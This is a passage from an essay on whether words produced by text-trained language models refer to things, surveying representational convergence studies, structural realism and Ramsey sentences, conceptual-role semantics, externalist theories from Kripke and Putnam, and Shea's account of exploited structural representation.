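In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity are inflated for large networks. Longer vectors produce more agreement by chance, and researchers tend to report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to match. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models then dropped from 0.86 to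 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near which, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports, across 204 pairs of models, that agreement weakens as the test requires closer similarity values. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is already a coarse measure, so even the remaining agreement is mostly about broad categories.

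There are also theoretical reasons to expect only a partial match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of a thing from another view of it. It proves that two such models, trained separately on different media, learn the same representation up to a rotation if both media depict the same world and the views paired in training relate the same states of that world. The paper finds next-word prediction very inefficient for this purpose. A text model trained to predict representations matched vision better than language models 660 times its size. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that larger models won't remove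 the mismatch because it comes from the data.

### From weak reference to strong

If matching structure is enough for weak reference, the evidence supports weak reference to broad visual categories, but gives much less support for finer ones, such as particular dog breeds.

It is harder to say whether the resemblance between language models and vision models supports strong reference, because a vision model is itself only a representation of the world. Li and colleagues argue that the two resemble each other because both model the world, and that they have nothing else in common. But both also reflect human interests, since people write about and photograph dogs more than gravel. Some of the vision models also learned from category labels supplied by people. Li and colleagues recognise this second problem and rely most on vision models trained without labels.

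Comparing a language model directly with the world wouldn't avoid the difficulty. The comparison needs a table of how things in the world are related, and someone has to measure those things and write the table down. That table is itself a representation, just as an atlas is. Experiments that compare structures therefore can't establish strong reference, in models or in people, without an argument about what makes something a representation.

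Step 5 is meant to supply this argument, but it faces one of the traditional objections to structural accounts that Søgaard lists. A street map and the streets match each other equally well, but the streets don't represent the map. Sharing structure can't be enough by itself, because it goes both ways and representing doesn't. Søgaard's extra condition helps because the match explains how a driver uses the map to find the way, while it explains no similar use of the streets.

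## The view that such models know relations but not the things related

A more cautious conclusion from the same evidence is that a text-trained model knows how things are related without knowing what any of them is. It might know that orange lies between red and yellow, but know only facts of that kind about orange. Long before language models existed, philosophers of science developed a similar view of human knowledge, called epistemic structural realism.

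### Structure inferred from its effects

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave an early version in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), where he considered what we can infer about physical objects from our percepts, such as a colour as someone sees it or a note as someone hears it. He assumed that when two simultaneous percepts differ, their causes differ in some corresponding way. A listener can order notes by pitch, so it must also be possible to order their causes by some characteristic. But the listener can't tell what that characteristic is like, and it needn't resemble pitch as we hear it. Russell concluded that from perceptions "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

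Russell defined sameness of structure as an isomorphism between two systems of relations, like the one between a gramophone record and the music it plays. Such systems share all their logical properties. If one relation is transitive, for example, its counterpart is too. These properties include everything mathematics can express, which in Russell's view is all that physics contains. A blind man could therefore know the whole of physics, though a sighted person would know something he didn't.

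We can infer even the structure of the world only partly from our percepts. Someone half a mile away can frown without looking any different to us, and water that causes typhoid can look just like water that doesn't. Different percepts must have different causes, but different causes can produce the same percept, so perception is at best a homomorphism from causes to percepts.

A similar inference from text is weaker. Two people can describe the same sunset differently, so different sentences can be about the same thing. Some of the structure in a body of text comes from the writers, and a model has to separate it from the structure of what they describe.

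The modern debate began with the philosopher John Worrall in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, Worrall wanted to do justice to two arguments that seemed to conflict. The success of science would be astonishing if its theories weren't roughly true, yet many successful theories have been wrong about what exists. Worrall's main example was the physics of light. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin-Jean Fresnel treated light as vibrations in an elastic solid, the ether, and derived equations for how much of it a surface reflects. For light that meets the surface head-on, the reflected fraction is

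((n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂))²,

where n₁ and n₂ measure how much each material slows light. They are about 1 for air and 1.5 for glass, so a pane's front surface reflects about 4 per cent. James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as waves in an electromagnetic field, and modern physics has no elastic ether. But Maxwell's theory gives the same equations. Worrall argued that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about its structure. The example is unusually tidy, since old equations often survive only as approximations to new ones.

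### The Ramsey sentence

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey devised a way to state what a theory claims about structure without naming the unobserved things it describes. Take a theory with three sentences about plastic rods:

1. Any rod rubbed with fur is charged.
2. Any charged rod attracts scraps of paper.
3. Any two charged rods repel each other.

We can see rubbing, attraction and repulsion, but not charge. To form the Ramsey sentence, replace "charged" with a variable and state that something fits it:

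There is a property X such that any rod rubbed with fur has X, any rod with X attracts scraps of paper, and any two rods with X repel each other.

In symbols, write F(r) for "r has been rubbed with fur", A(r) for "r attracts scraps of paper" and P(r, s) for "r and s repel each other", where r and s are different rods:

∃X [∀r (F(r) → X(r)) ∧ ∀r (X(r) → A(r)) ∧ ∀r∀s ((X(r) ∧ X(s)) → P(r, s))].

The word "charged" has gone, but we can still derive every prediction the theory made about what we can see, such as that two rubbed rods will repel each other. The method works for theories of any size. *Ramseyfication and structural realism* writes a whole theory as one formula, G(Q₁, …, Qₙ, T₁, …, Tₘ), in which the Qs are observational terms and the Ts theoretical ones. Its Ramsey sentence is

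∃X₁ … ∃Xₘ G(Q₁, …, Qₙ, X₁, …, Xₘ).

A structural realist can take this sentence to state what the theory lets us know, but it may be too weak for that. If rubbed rods do behave as predicted, the property of having been rubbed with fur fits the description of X, so the sentence could be true even if charge did not exist. Newman's objection develops this problem.

### A theory with every term replaced

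Now replace the observational terms too:

There are properties F, X and A and a relation P such that everything with F has X, everything with X has A, and any two things with X stand in relation P.

This is still true of the rods, and it is also true of dogs. Let F be the property of being a spaniel, X the property of being a dog, and A the property of being a mammal. Let P be the relation of belonging to the same species.

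One can think of a language model's training text as an enormous theory of this kind. The model starts with no information about what "Oslo", "Norway" or "capital" stands for, so each word is in effect a variable. The model can learn how these variables occur together. Text isn't strictly a theory, since it contains questions, novels and contradictions, so an interpretation could make much of it true, but not all. A longer text also rules out more interpretations. Enough added sentences about electricity, for example, would rule out the dogs. Newman's objection again bears on whether any amount of text could leave only the intended interpretation.

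The comparison with science fails for observational terms. A scientist's words "fur" and "paper" are tied to things anyone can see, while a text-trained model has no terms tied to the world in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* describes two ways of distinguishing theoretical terms from others. On the first, the non-theoretical terms are those people understood before the theory was introduced. A text-trained model has no earlier vocabulary, and learns "rubbed" in the same way as "charged". On the second, a term is theoretical if every method of finding out what it applies to depends on some law of the theory. Force is theoretical in Newtonian mechanics because every way of measuring it relies on a law of mechanics, whereas distance can be measured with a ruler without relying on one. A text-trained model's only evidence that something is turquoise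 is other sentences, so all its words for things in the world are theoretical.

The model does have access to the tokens themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rudolf Carnap defined observability relative to an organism, so what is observable can differ between organisms. If we extend this to language models, a model's observations are tokens and their order. The text is then the model's data instead of its theory. The theory would be a hypothesis about what produced the data, namely that there are things related in certain ways and people who write these tokens because of them.

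That would put the model in much the position Russell thought we are all in, inferring hidden causes from their effects. But the tokens tie the model's states only to the word "Oslo". The city itself remains a variable in the model's hypothesis, described as whatever plays a certain role in causing people to write the word. It is also an open question whether any particular model represents such causes or only the patterns in the tokens.

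### Meaning as conceptual role

One response is that a model that has only relations isn't missing much. According to conceptual-role semantics, a concept's meaning depends on how it connects with other concepts. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill apply this theory to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They reply to Bender and Koller that reference can't determine meaning, because we understand many words without knowing everything they refer to, or even when they refer to nothing.

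One of their examples is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, yet we would recognise each as a stamp because we know that a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. If the meaning of "payment" expands to include credit cards, we know at once that a credit card can buy a stamp.

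Another example is f = m·a, force equals mass times acceleration. The equation states how the three terms are related without defining any of them. Few people can say much more about what force or mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about them are meaningful. Piantadosi and Hill therefore propose looking for meaning in the relations among a system's internal states, which its training data and architecture alone may not reveal. Text can help a model learn these relations because human concepts shaped the text, just as the Moon's movements can support a theory of gravity because gravity produced them.

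The equation also illustrates a weakness in the theory. The equation "distance equals speed times time" has the same form, so the form alone can't make f stand for force. People can distinguish the two equations because they also connect force with pushing and lifting, which they have done and felt. A model has only the further connections among the words. Piantadosi and Hill say that the right relations allow one to determine what a word refers to, but this seems to require that some of the related concepts already apply to things. For example, knowing that stamps go on letters helps someone identify a stamp only if they can already identify a letter.

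Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, more important for some concepts than for others, and they don't claim that models have fully human concepts. The word "water" already had meaning before people knew that water was H₂O, and the discovery enriched their concept of it. Similarly, the octopus could have parts of the concept "coconut" without knowing what coconuts look like. This is plausible for "stamp", since a stamp can look like almost anything, but less convincing for "turquoise", since that word mostly conveys how turquoise looks.

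### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a related view in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He argues that a mind that has never had any senses, which he calls a pure thinker, is possible in principle. It could do arithmetic, think that it exists, and form hypotheses about the world outside itself, for example that there are quantities q, r and s that obey certain laws. Such a hypothesis is in effect a Ramsey sentence. But the pure thinker couldn't fully have the concept of red. At best it would be like Mary, a character in a well-known thought experiment, who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Chalmers concludes that, at least about non-mental reality, pure thinkers would be "largely *structuralist* thinkers".

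A language model isn't a pure thinker in the strictest sense, because it receives text. Whether receiving text counts as having a sense depends on what a sense requires. Chalmers distinguishes receiving input from the environment, having sensory experience, and representing things in an analogue way, as a picture does. Text clearly provides input from the environment. A language model is closer to what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, a pure thinker that can also use language. If someone told a thinker/talker "I am conscious", it would know at least that it had received those words, and with enough input it could form theories about the world that produced them. Those theories would treat tokens as observations, as Carnap's definition allows.

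Chalmers counts *cause* and *law* as structural concepts, along with logical and mathematical ones. A pure thinker can therefore think that one thing causes another, whereas purely mathematical concepts would let it think only that some relation holds between them. In his work on scepticism, Chalmers also holds that concepts such as *mass* are entirely structural, because "mass" means whatever property plays a certain role. On that view, a text-trained model could in principle grasp mass as well as a physicist does, and would fall short mainly on concepts tied to experience, such as *red* and *painful*.

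Chalmers rebuts one reason for denying that language models think, namely that they have no senses, but he doesn't claim that they do think. His argument also leaves a thinker/talker two partial ways to have the concept of red, through its place in a structure or through deference to people who can see. Deference would let the thinker/talker refer to red things without knowing what red looks like, so a limit on what a model knows needn't limit what its words refer to.

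### The structure of language itself

Structural realism can also support a claim about language rather than the world. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, James Ladyman, a structural realist, and Ryan Nefdt, a philosopher of linguistics, compare language models with the models that scientists build. They say that language models capture some of the "modal structure" of language, which includes what could or must happen as well as what does happen. Kepler's model of the solar system, for example, describes how the planets move without describing the forces that move them. It still does more than summarise past sightings. It places Venus's orbit inside the Earth's, which implies that Venus must show a full set of phases.

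Ladyman and Nefdt's evidence includes experiments on grammar. In one, a network predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time even with up to four distracting words between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the old cabinet are". A network that relied only on the nearest noun would often get such sentences wrong. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that a model may follow the structure of language without using the mechanisms people use, and suggest that language models lie somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the heavens.

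They reserve judgement on whether models also capture structure beyond language, such as knowledge of the world. A sceptic about text-only models could accept everything they claim. To conclude that models also capture the structure of colours, one needs evidence that language conveys the relations among colours to someone who has never seen them.

### Colour words and people born blind

People blind from birth provide such evidence, because they learn colour words from other people. In *Age at onset of blindness and the development of the semantics of color names* (1978), the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people blind from early in life, people who lost their sight later and sighted people to judge how similar colours were from their names alone. Multidimensional scaling of the early-blind group's judgements produced an arrangement much like the colour wheel.

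Shepard returned to the question with Lynn Cooper in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992). People with red-green colour blindness produced a distorted wheel when they judged colours they were shown, with reds and greens too close together, but a much more normal one when they were given only the names. They had learned relations among colours that their eyes couldn't show them. The judgements of totally blind participants, who could use only names, followed the sighted pattern less closely. Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis found broad agreement between blind and sighted people in *Colour envisioned* (2018), though the blind participants differed more from one another.

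Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues studied more than colour similarity in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), comparing about twenty people blind from birth with a similar number of sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned similarly about why things have their colours. They expected two bananas to share a colour because bananas are a natural kind, and two stop signs to share one because the colour serves a purpose, but were less confident about two cars. Language had apparently conveyed a general understanding of colour better than individual facts about it.

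Blind people may also use their colour knowledge differently. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill reported in 2007 that colour influenced sighted people's judgements of how similar fruits and vegetables were, but not the judgements of people born blind, even those who knew the colours. A person can therefore know how colours are related without relying on colour to compare things.

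On Russell's view, blind people know some of the structure of colour but lack acquaintance with its quality. Bedny and her colleagues object to the idea, dating back to John Locke, that a blind person can learn facts about colours but can't understand them. The two positions are compatible if someone can understand why bananas share a colour without knowing what yellow looks like. Chalmers would say that a blind person only partially grasps the concept *yellow* and defers to sighted people for the rest.

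The comparison with language models is helpful but limited. A person born blind has touched fruit, felt warmth and heard traffic, so when someone says that red is a warm colour or that ripe tomatoes are red, most of the other words are already tied to experience. Colour words are like "charged" in the theory of the rods, a few variables among many observational terms. In a text-trained model, "warm" and "ripe" are variables too. The human results therefore show that words can convey relations among colours to someone who already understands much else, but not to a learner who has only words. The modest match that Abdou and colleagues found between models' colour states and a standard colour system is more direct evidence of this.

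### Relations stored apart from names

If models know relations without knowing the things related, one might expect them to store the two separately. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave 11 language models short prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships that the prompt implied but didn't state. The 14 versions of the task included family trees, age comparisons and biological networks. Sufficiently large models answered reliably on most versions, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

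The main experiment combined a model's internal states from two prompts. Suppose a second prompt states that Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the first "Beth" in the Alice prompt with its vectors for the first "Eve" in the second prompt. If the vectors for "Eve" contained the attribute "has mother Daisy", the model should have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, it treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, which suggests that the place didn't depend on the name.

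Qin and colleagues then tested whether a vector is approximately the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_role(s),

where n is the name, s is the role, and the two functions φ give the corresponding vectors. If this is right, subtracting the vector for a name in one role from the vector for the same name in another should cancel the name and leave only the difference between the roles. The researchers calculated this difference from one set of names. They added it to the vector for one person in a different family and subtracted it from the vector for another. The model then answered as if the two people had exchanged places. The method worked in most of the models and tasks.

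The models mostly stored the relationships as separate links, from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, rather than giving each person a position on an overall map. They combined the links when a question required it. When the researchers altered only the stored information that led from Alice's role back to her name, a model answered that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. A single consistent family tree couldn't produce both answers.

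This is close to a Ramsey sentence. The model represents that something has a daughter who has a daughter, and it attaches the names separately. When the names are random strings, the model has almost no other information about the people, but it can still reason about them. However, the models learned these relationships from the prompt. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that models store facts learned in training differently, by adding attributes to the vectors for the things those facts are about, so the results may not apply to what a model knows about Oslo. The part of the vector that carries "identity" may also identify only a name. And the relation "has daughter" remains an ordinary English phrase, which the model can use because its training text included other descriptions of mothers and daughters.

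## The view that reference is handed down by human writers

On a structural view, a model's word "Oslo" can refer to the city only through its relations to other words. Philosophers who think a model inherits reference from human writers look instead at where the word came from. On their view, the model's "Oslo" refers to the city even if the model gets many facts about the city wrong.

The argument relies on externalism about reference, the doctrine that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's head, such as the word's history and how other people use it. Philosophers developed externalism in the 1970s to explain human language.

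### Kripke's chain

The early externalists argued against the description theory of names. On that theory, a speaker associates a name with certain descriptions, and the name refers to whatever fits most of them. A Ramsey sentence similarly picks something out as whatever fits a description. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that most names don't work like this.

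Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. They couldn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist, but they can still talk about Feynman.

Other speakers have a description that fits only one person, but that person may be the wrong one. Often the only thing people have heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms proves every truth about whole numbers). Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt really did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The description theory implies that people who say "Gödel" in this case are talking about Schmidt, and Kripke thinks they plainly are not. He also gives the real case of Giuseppe Peano, whom people credit with the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first and that Peano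 acknowledged this in a footnote. People who make this mistake are still talking about Peano rather than Dedekind, so what they say is false.

Kripke's alternative begins with a "baptism", in which someone names a thing, usually by pointing at it, though a description can also work. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier could have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, by describing it as the planet disturbing the orbits of others. Other people then learn the name from those who already use it, and pass it on. Each learner must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. This series of uses is called a causal-historical chain, and a speaker at the far end refers to whatever received the name at the start.

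The speaker doesn't need to know anything that singles out the referent, or even how the name reached them. Suppose someone learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but wrongly thinks they learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that this person still refers to the orator, because only the actual chain of communication matters. He called his account "a better picture" and not a complete theory, since some chains don't preserve reference. For example, "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't talking about him.

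### Twin Earth, elms and arthritis

In *Meaning and reference*, Hilary Putnam (1973) made a similar case about words for kinds of thing. He argued that two assumptions philosophers had made can't both be true. The first is that knowing a term's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that the meaning determines the term's extension, the set of things it applies to.

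His best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people also speak English. The liquid in its rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before either planet had modern chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the Earth speaker's word referred to H₂O and the Twin Earth speaker's to XYZ, because those were the liquids their communities had always used the word for. A speaker can therefore refer to water without knowing what makes something water.

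A speaker also doesn't need to be able to recognise the thing a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. But if such a person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must apply only to beeches. Putnam attributed this to a division of linguistic labour. Some members of a community know how to identify beeches, and the rest can use the word because they rely on those who do. This reliance is called deference.

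In 1979, Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient tells a doctor that arthritis has spread to their thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient is wrong, and accepts the doctor's correction. Burge imagines another community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including some in the thigh. A patient there could have the same bodily history and say the same words, but would have a different belief, which might be true. What each patient believes depends partly on how other people use the word, so someone can have a concept and still misunderstand it.

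### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. They imagine Luke, a logic student who first hears of Peano from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts the claim to a friend at a picnic, where ants happen to trace what look like the same words in the sand. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything.

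Luke differs from the ants because the name "Peano" reached him through a series of uses that goes back to Peano, whereas the ants' pattern has no such history. The difference can't be that Luke has good information about Peano, because his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. He can't even safely infer that people used that name for Peano while Peano was alive, since both men might have been known as "Georg Kreisel" and acquired their present names later.

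A model that trains on the same article and then produces the same sentence seems to be in Luke's position. Sceptics such as Bender and Koller object that a model receives only form, which can't determine what words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a model receives "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of referential use". Such a history can determine what a word refers to even when the user has no access to it, as in Luke's case.

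This is a good reply to the claim that nothing connects a model's words to things. It is less effective against Bender and Koller's own argument, which mainly concerns what a learner can work out from form. The octopus can't discover a word's history by studying the signals in the cable. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge the difference and ask only whether a model's words refer, not whether the model understands them.

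Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the right way. They call this a tricky question and say they have no decisive argument. One reason to count models as members is that they use language in fairly ordinary ways. If membership also requires drawing the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree", models should be able to do so, because connections between words are what they learn. A model's vectors can also show which sense of a word is in use, such as whether the "kiwi" that Kim won't eat is a fruit or a bird. One reason against counting them is that membership may require an intention to use words as others do, though Mandelkern and Linzen warn against demanding more of models than of young children.

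They end with Izzy, a person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that when he writes "Peano" he refers to Peano. The example makes it plausible that contact with text alone is enough for reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is human and readers will assume he has intentions.

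### From names to kinds

The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), gives a more definite answer. Koch assumes, as many sceptics do, that language models have no mental states and therefore no intentions. The argument is that names in their output refer anyway:

1. Once someone has fixed what a name refers to, others can borrow it.
2. To borrow a name, a speaker must do something to ensure that their future use continues the earlier use. People can do this by intending to use the name as others do.
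3. After that, the name keeps its reference unless the speaker decides to use it differently. People mostly use names automatically, without forming a new intention each time.
4. Next-word training makes a model use words as its training texts use them. This ensures continuity without an intention, and a model without intentions can't decide to depart from the earlier use.
5. So names in a model's output refer to what they referred to in the training texts.

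The fourth step is the most disputable. Koch defends it by arguing that Kripke required an intention only to exclude cases like the aardvark, and that the design of a language model excludes them too. The design excludes them only because of how developers train current models, since someone could train a system to use words deviantly. Critics doubt that design can replace intention, and ask why the chain should lead to the city and not to some rival referent.

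The argument concerns what the words refer to and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything. Koch also thinks the octopus story is a poor test of reference, because it requires an ability to pick out coconuts. Kripke's examples suggest that speakers don't need such an ability to refer to things.

Koch then extends the argument to words for kinds. Kripke held that people can fix the reference of "gold" much as they fix that of a name, by deciding that it applies to the substance that certain items, or almost all of them, are made of. Later speakers learn the word without seeing those items or knowing their chemistry. If training can transmit the reference of "Obama", it should also be able to transmit that of "gold", "tiger" and "electron". Following the philosopher Christian Nimtz, Koch includes a wider class of "paradigm terms", which apply to whatever is relevantly like certain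 actual examples. "Water", for instance, applies to whatever is the same liquid as a sample. Social terms such as "money" and "point guard" may work similarly, and so may "turquoise", if it applies to whatever has the same colour as certain stones.

### Externalism without human psychology

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are less willing to apply Kripke's account to machines unchanged. They agree that one can't tell what a network represents from its internal computations alone, just as one can't tell what makes a banknote valuable from its molecules. But they argue that philosophers have built too many human peculiarities into externalism. They propose removing these peculiarities separately for different kinds of system, while keeping the general pattern.

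Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that estimates whether borrowers are high risk. It has never taken part in a baptism and has no intention to use a label as others do. They suggest that its training takes the place of the baptism. People label past borrowers as high or low risk, and a scoring rule penalises the network when its estimates differ from the labels. The network's output is about high risk because that is the property it was trained to detect.

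The choice of scoring rule might affect which property the network detects. Suppose a borrower is high risk, and the network gives this a probability of p. One common rule gives a penalty proportional to (1 − p)², and another gives −log p. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first penalty rises by less than 2 per cent, but the second rises by 50 per cent. Training with the second rule therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly, so two networks trained on the same cases might detect slightly different properties. Where externalism leaves several interpretations open, Cappelen and Dever favour the one that would give the system's users the most knowledge.

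For names, they adapt a theory from Gareth Evans, who held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. In Evans's example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first, "Turnip" refers to the man who left. As the villagers learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source of what they associate with the name, and it comes to refer to him. On this theory, SmartCredit's data on a borrower named Lucie are about Lucie if she is their dominant source, even if some of the data are wrong. Koch applies Evans's theory to language models by treating statistics about the words around a name as the associated information, and tracing them back to what the original writers knew.

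Extending Cappelen and Dever's proposal about training to language models may help the sceptic, because next-word training compares a model's predictions with words rather than with labels for things.

### Sharing concepts through language

Patrick Butlin has a similar concern about language models. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference in chatbots but not in bare language models. He reasoned that what a system represents depends on its function. A bare model's function is to continue text, so it needs information only about words. A medical chatbot is supposed to diagnose its users, so it needs information about rashes and headaches, even if that information arrives as text.

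A chatbot must also share the concepts that people express with these words. Externalists have offered three accounts of how language allows people to share concepts, and Butlin argues that a chatbot could satisfy any of them:

- **Deference.** The user of a word is disposed to correct their use to match that of people who know better. Suppose a chatbot calls a drawing in marker pen a "tattoo", and a user corrects it. If it then changes how it uses the word, it is deferring to the user.
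- **Treating uses as co-referring.** People normally take it for granted that others' uses of a word refer to the same thing as their own. A chatbot can likewise connect a user's word "shingles" directly with its stored information about shingles, without first working out which disease the user means.
- **Covariation.** A concept is about what it reliably tracks, and other people can help with the tracking. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can rely on a friend who always mentions hearing one. Similarly, if an internal state of a chatbot becomes active when users report headaches, it tracks headaches.

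These are competing accounts of how people share concepts, so a chatbot needs to meet the conditions of only the correct one, and none of them requires it to have felt a headache.

Butlin was writing about GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text. The contrast is less sharp for models also trained on human feedback, since that training can make giving true answers part of their task.

### Reference despite bad information

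A causal chain can give a word a particular referent even when the speaker's information fits something else better, which structure alone can't do. In the example with invented distances between Oslo, Berlin, Rome and Tunis, the best structural match reversed the order of the cities, so the model's state for "Oslo" matched Tunis. On the causal view, the word still refers to Oslo because the model learned it from people writing about Oslo, so the model is mistaken about the distances. A purely structural view would instead treat the same state as a fairly accurate representation of Tunis.

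Twin Earth is a more extreme case, because no improvement in the structural match would help determine what a word refers to. Before chemistry, people on the two planets could have written the same texts, and identical training on those texts would produce identical vectors. If externalism applies to models, one model's "water" would refer to H₂O and the other's to XYZ, even though the models had the same structure.

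However, the chain of uses passes on only words, and many of a model's internal states don't correspond to any word. If a direction among a model's vectors tracks latitude, for example, it formed during training rather than coming from a writer. Whether it represents latitude must therefore depend on something other than that chain, such as what the model does with it.

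## The view that structure counts only when the system uses it

A direction among a model's vectors could track latitude even if nothing the model does depends on it. Most philosophers who explain representation by matching structure would say that such a direction doesn't represent latitude, because a match counts only if a system uses it to succeed at something. Artiga (2026) includes use in the definition of a structural representation, which is a mechanism that uses a match between its own parts and some domain to carry out a task. But Artiga doubts that this concept can serve the purposes for which philosophers have recently used it.

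Philosophers add the condition of use because structural matches are easy to find. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns, mountains and rivers of India under some pairing. The British still went to great trouble to survey India, because a map shows distances on the ground as distances on paper, which people can easily see and compare.

### Shea's conditions

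Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argued that an isomorphism can help determine what something represents only if the system uses it. Shea's later work gives more exact conditions. Write V for a relation among a system's internal states, H for a relation among things outside, and f for the pairing of states with things. The match is then

V(a, b) if and only if H(f(a), f(b)).

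V represents H if the match also meets three conditions:

1. The system's processing responds to V in a systematic way.
2. H and the things it relates matter to the system, given what it has to achieve.
3. The match between V and H helps explain how the system achieves this, and not merely because the things outside match something else that does the explaining.

Shea illustrates why the system must be sensitive to V by supposing that neurons differ slightly in colour. Under some pairing of neurons with things around a person, the colour differences in that person's brain might match relations among those things. But no process in the brain takes colour differences as input, so the colours represent nothing.

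A system can also use its internal states without using the relations between them. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so we could order the calls by the predators' heights. But a monkey that hears the eagle call reacts to it without comparing it with the other two. Each call carries information about a predator, but the monkey doesn't use the ordering. Similarly, a successful probe for latitude shows that each place's vector carries information about where the place is, but the model may never compare one place with another.

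Rats seem to use such relations. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring spots come to activate one another, though the cells aren't laid out in the brain like a map. When the rat rests or is about to move, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. In a simplified version of current theories, the rat's brain runs through several sequences that end at a place where it has found food, and the rat takes the route with the shortest sequence.

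Here V is the tendency of two cells to activate each other, and H is the closeness of two places. The rat's planning depends on V, and H matters because the rat has to reach the food. The match between V and H helps explain why the rat can reach the food efficiently from many starting points. The same pattern of activation no doubt matches countless other relations, but none of those matches would explain how the rat finds its food.

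The requirement for a direct explanation rules out cases like the telephone engineer's diagram, which matches the streets but is useful because it matches the cables. A model's match with colours fails the same requirement if it is only a side effect of the model's match with word patterns.

A place cell fires when the rat is at a certain spot, whereas no state of a text-trained model responds to being in a place such as Oslo. The cell's firing helps settle what it stands for before anyone considers its relations to other cells.

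### Sensitivity and success in language models

Williams applies Shea's account to language models by asking whether a model's processing depends on the relations among its internal states, and whether its success depends on how closely those relations match something outside the model.

On sensitivity, Williams cites an experiment in which adding a vector to a model's state for a country tended to make the model output the country's capital. The same vector worked for many countries, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. This suggests that some models rely on certain differences between vectors, but it doesn't show that they rely on overall distance, or on whether one region of the space lies inside another. Researchers would have to test each relation separately.

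Søgaard believes that language models probably meet all of Shea's conditions. They draw inferences by vector arithmetic, and the studies Søgaard cites found that models performed better when their structure was more similar to that of databases of facts or of models of other languages. That is relevant evidence, but a better model may match both the world and the patterns of words more closely, so comparing good models with bad ones can't show which match explains the better performance.

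Williams's proposed test avoids this problem by changing the matches within a single model. A researcher might move the vector for Australia so that the usual step from country to capital ends nearer to "Canberra" in one condition and nearer to "Sydney" in the other, and see which change helps more. The test also works in reverse, because loosening the match the model relies on should do more damage than loosening the other.

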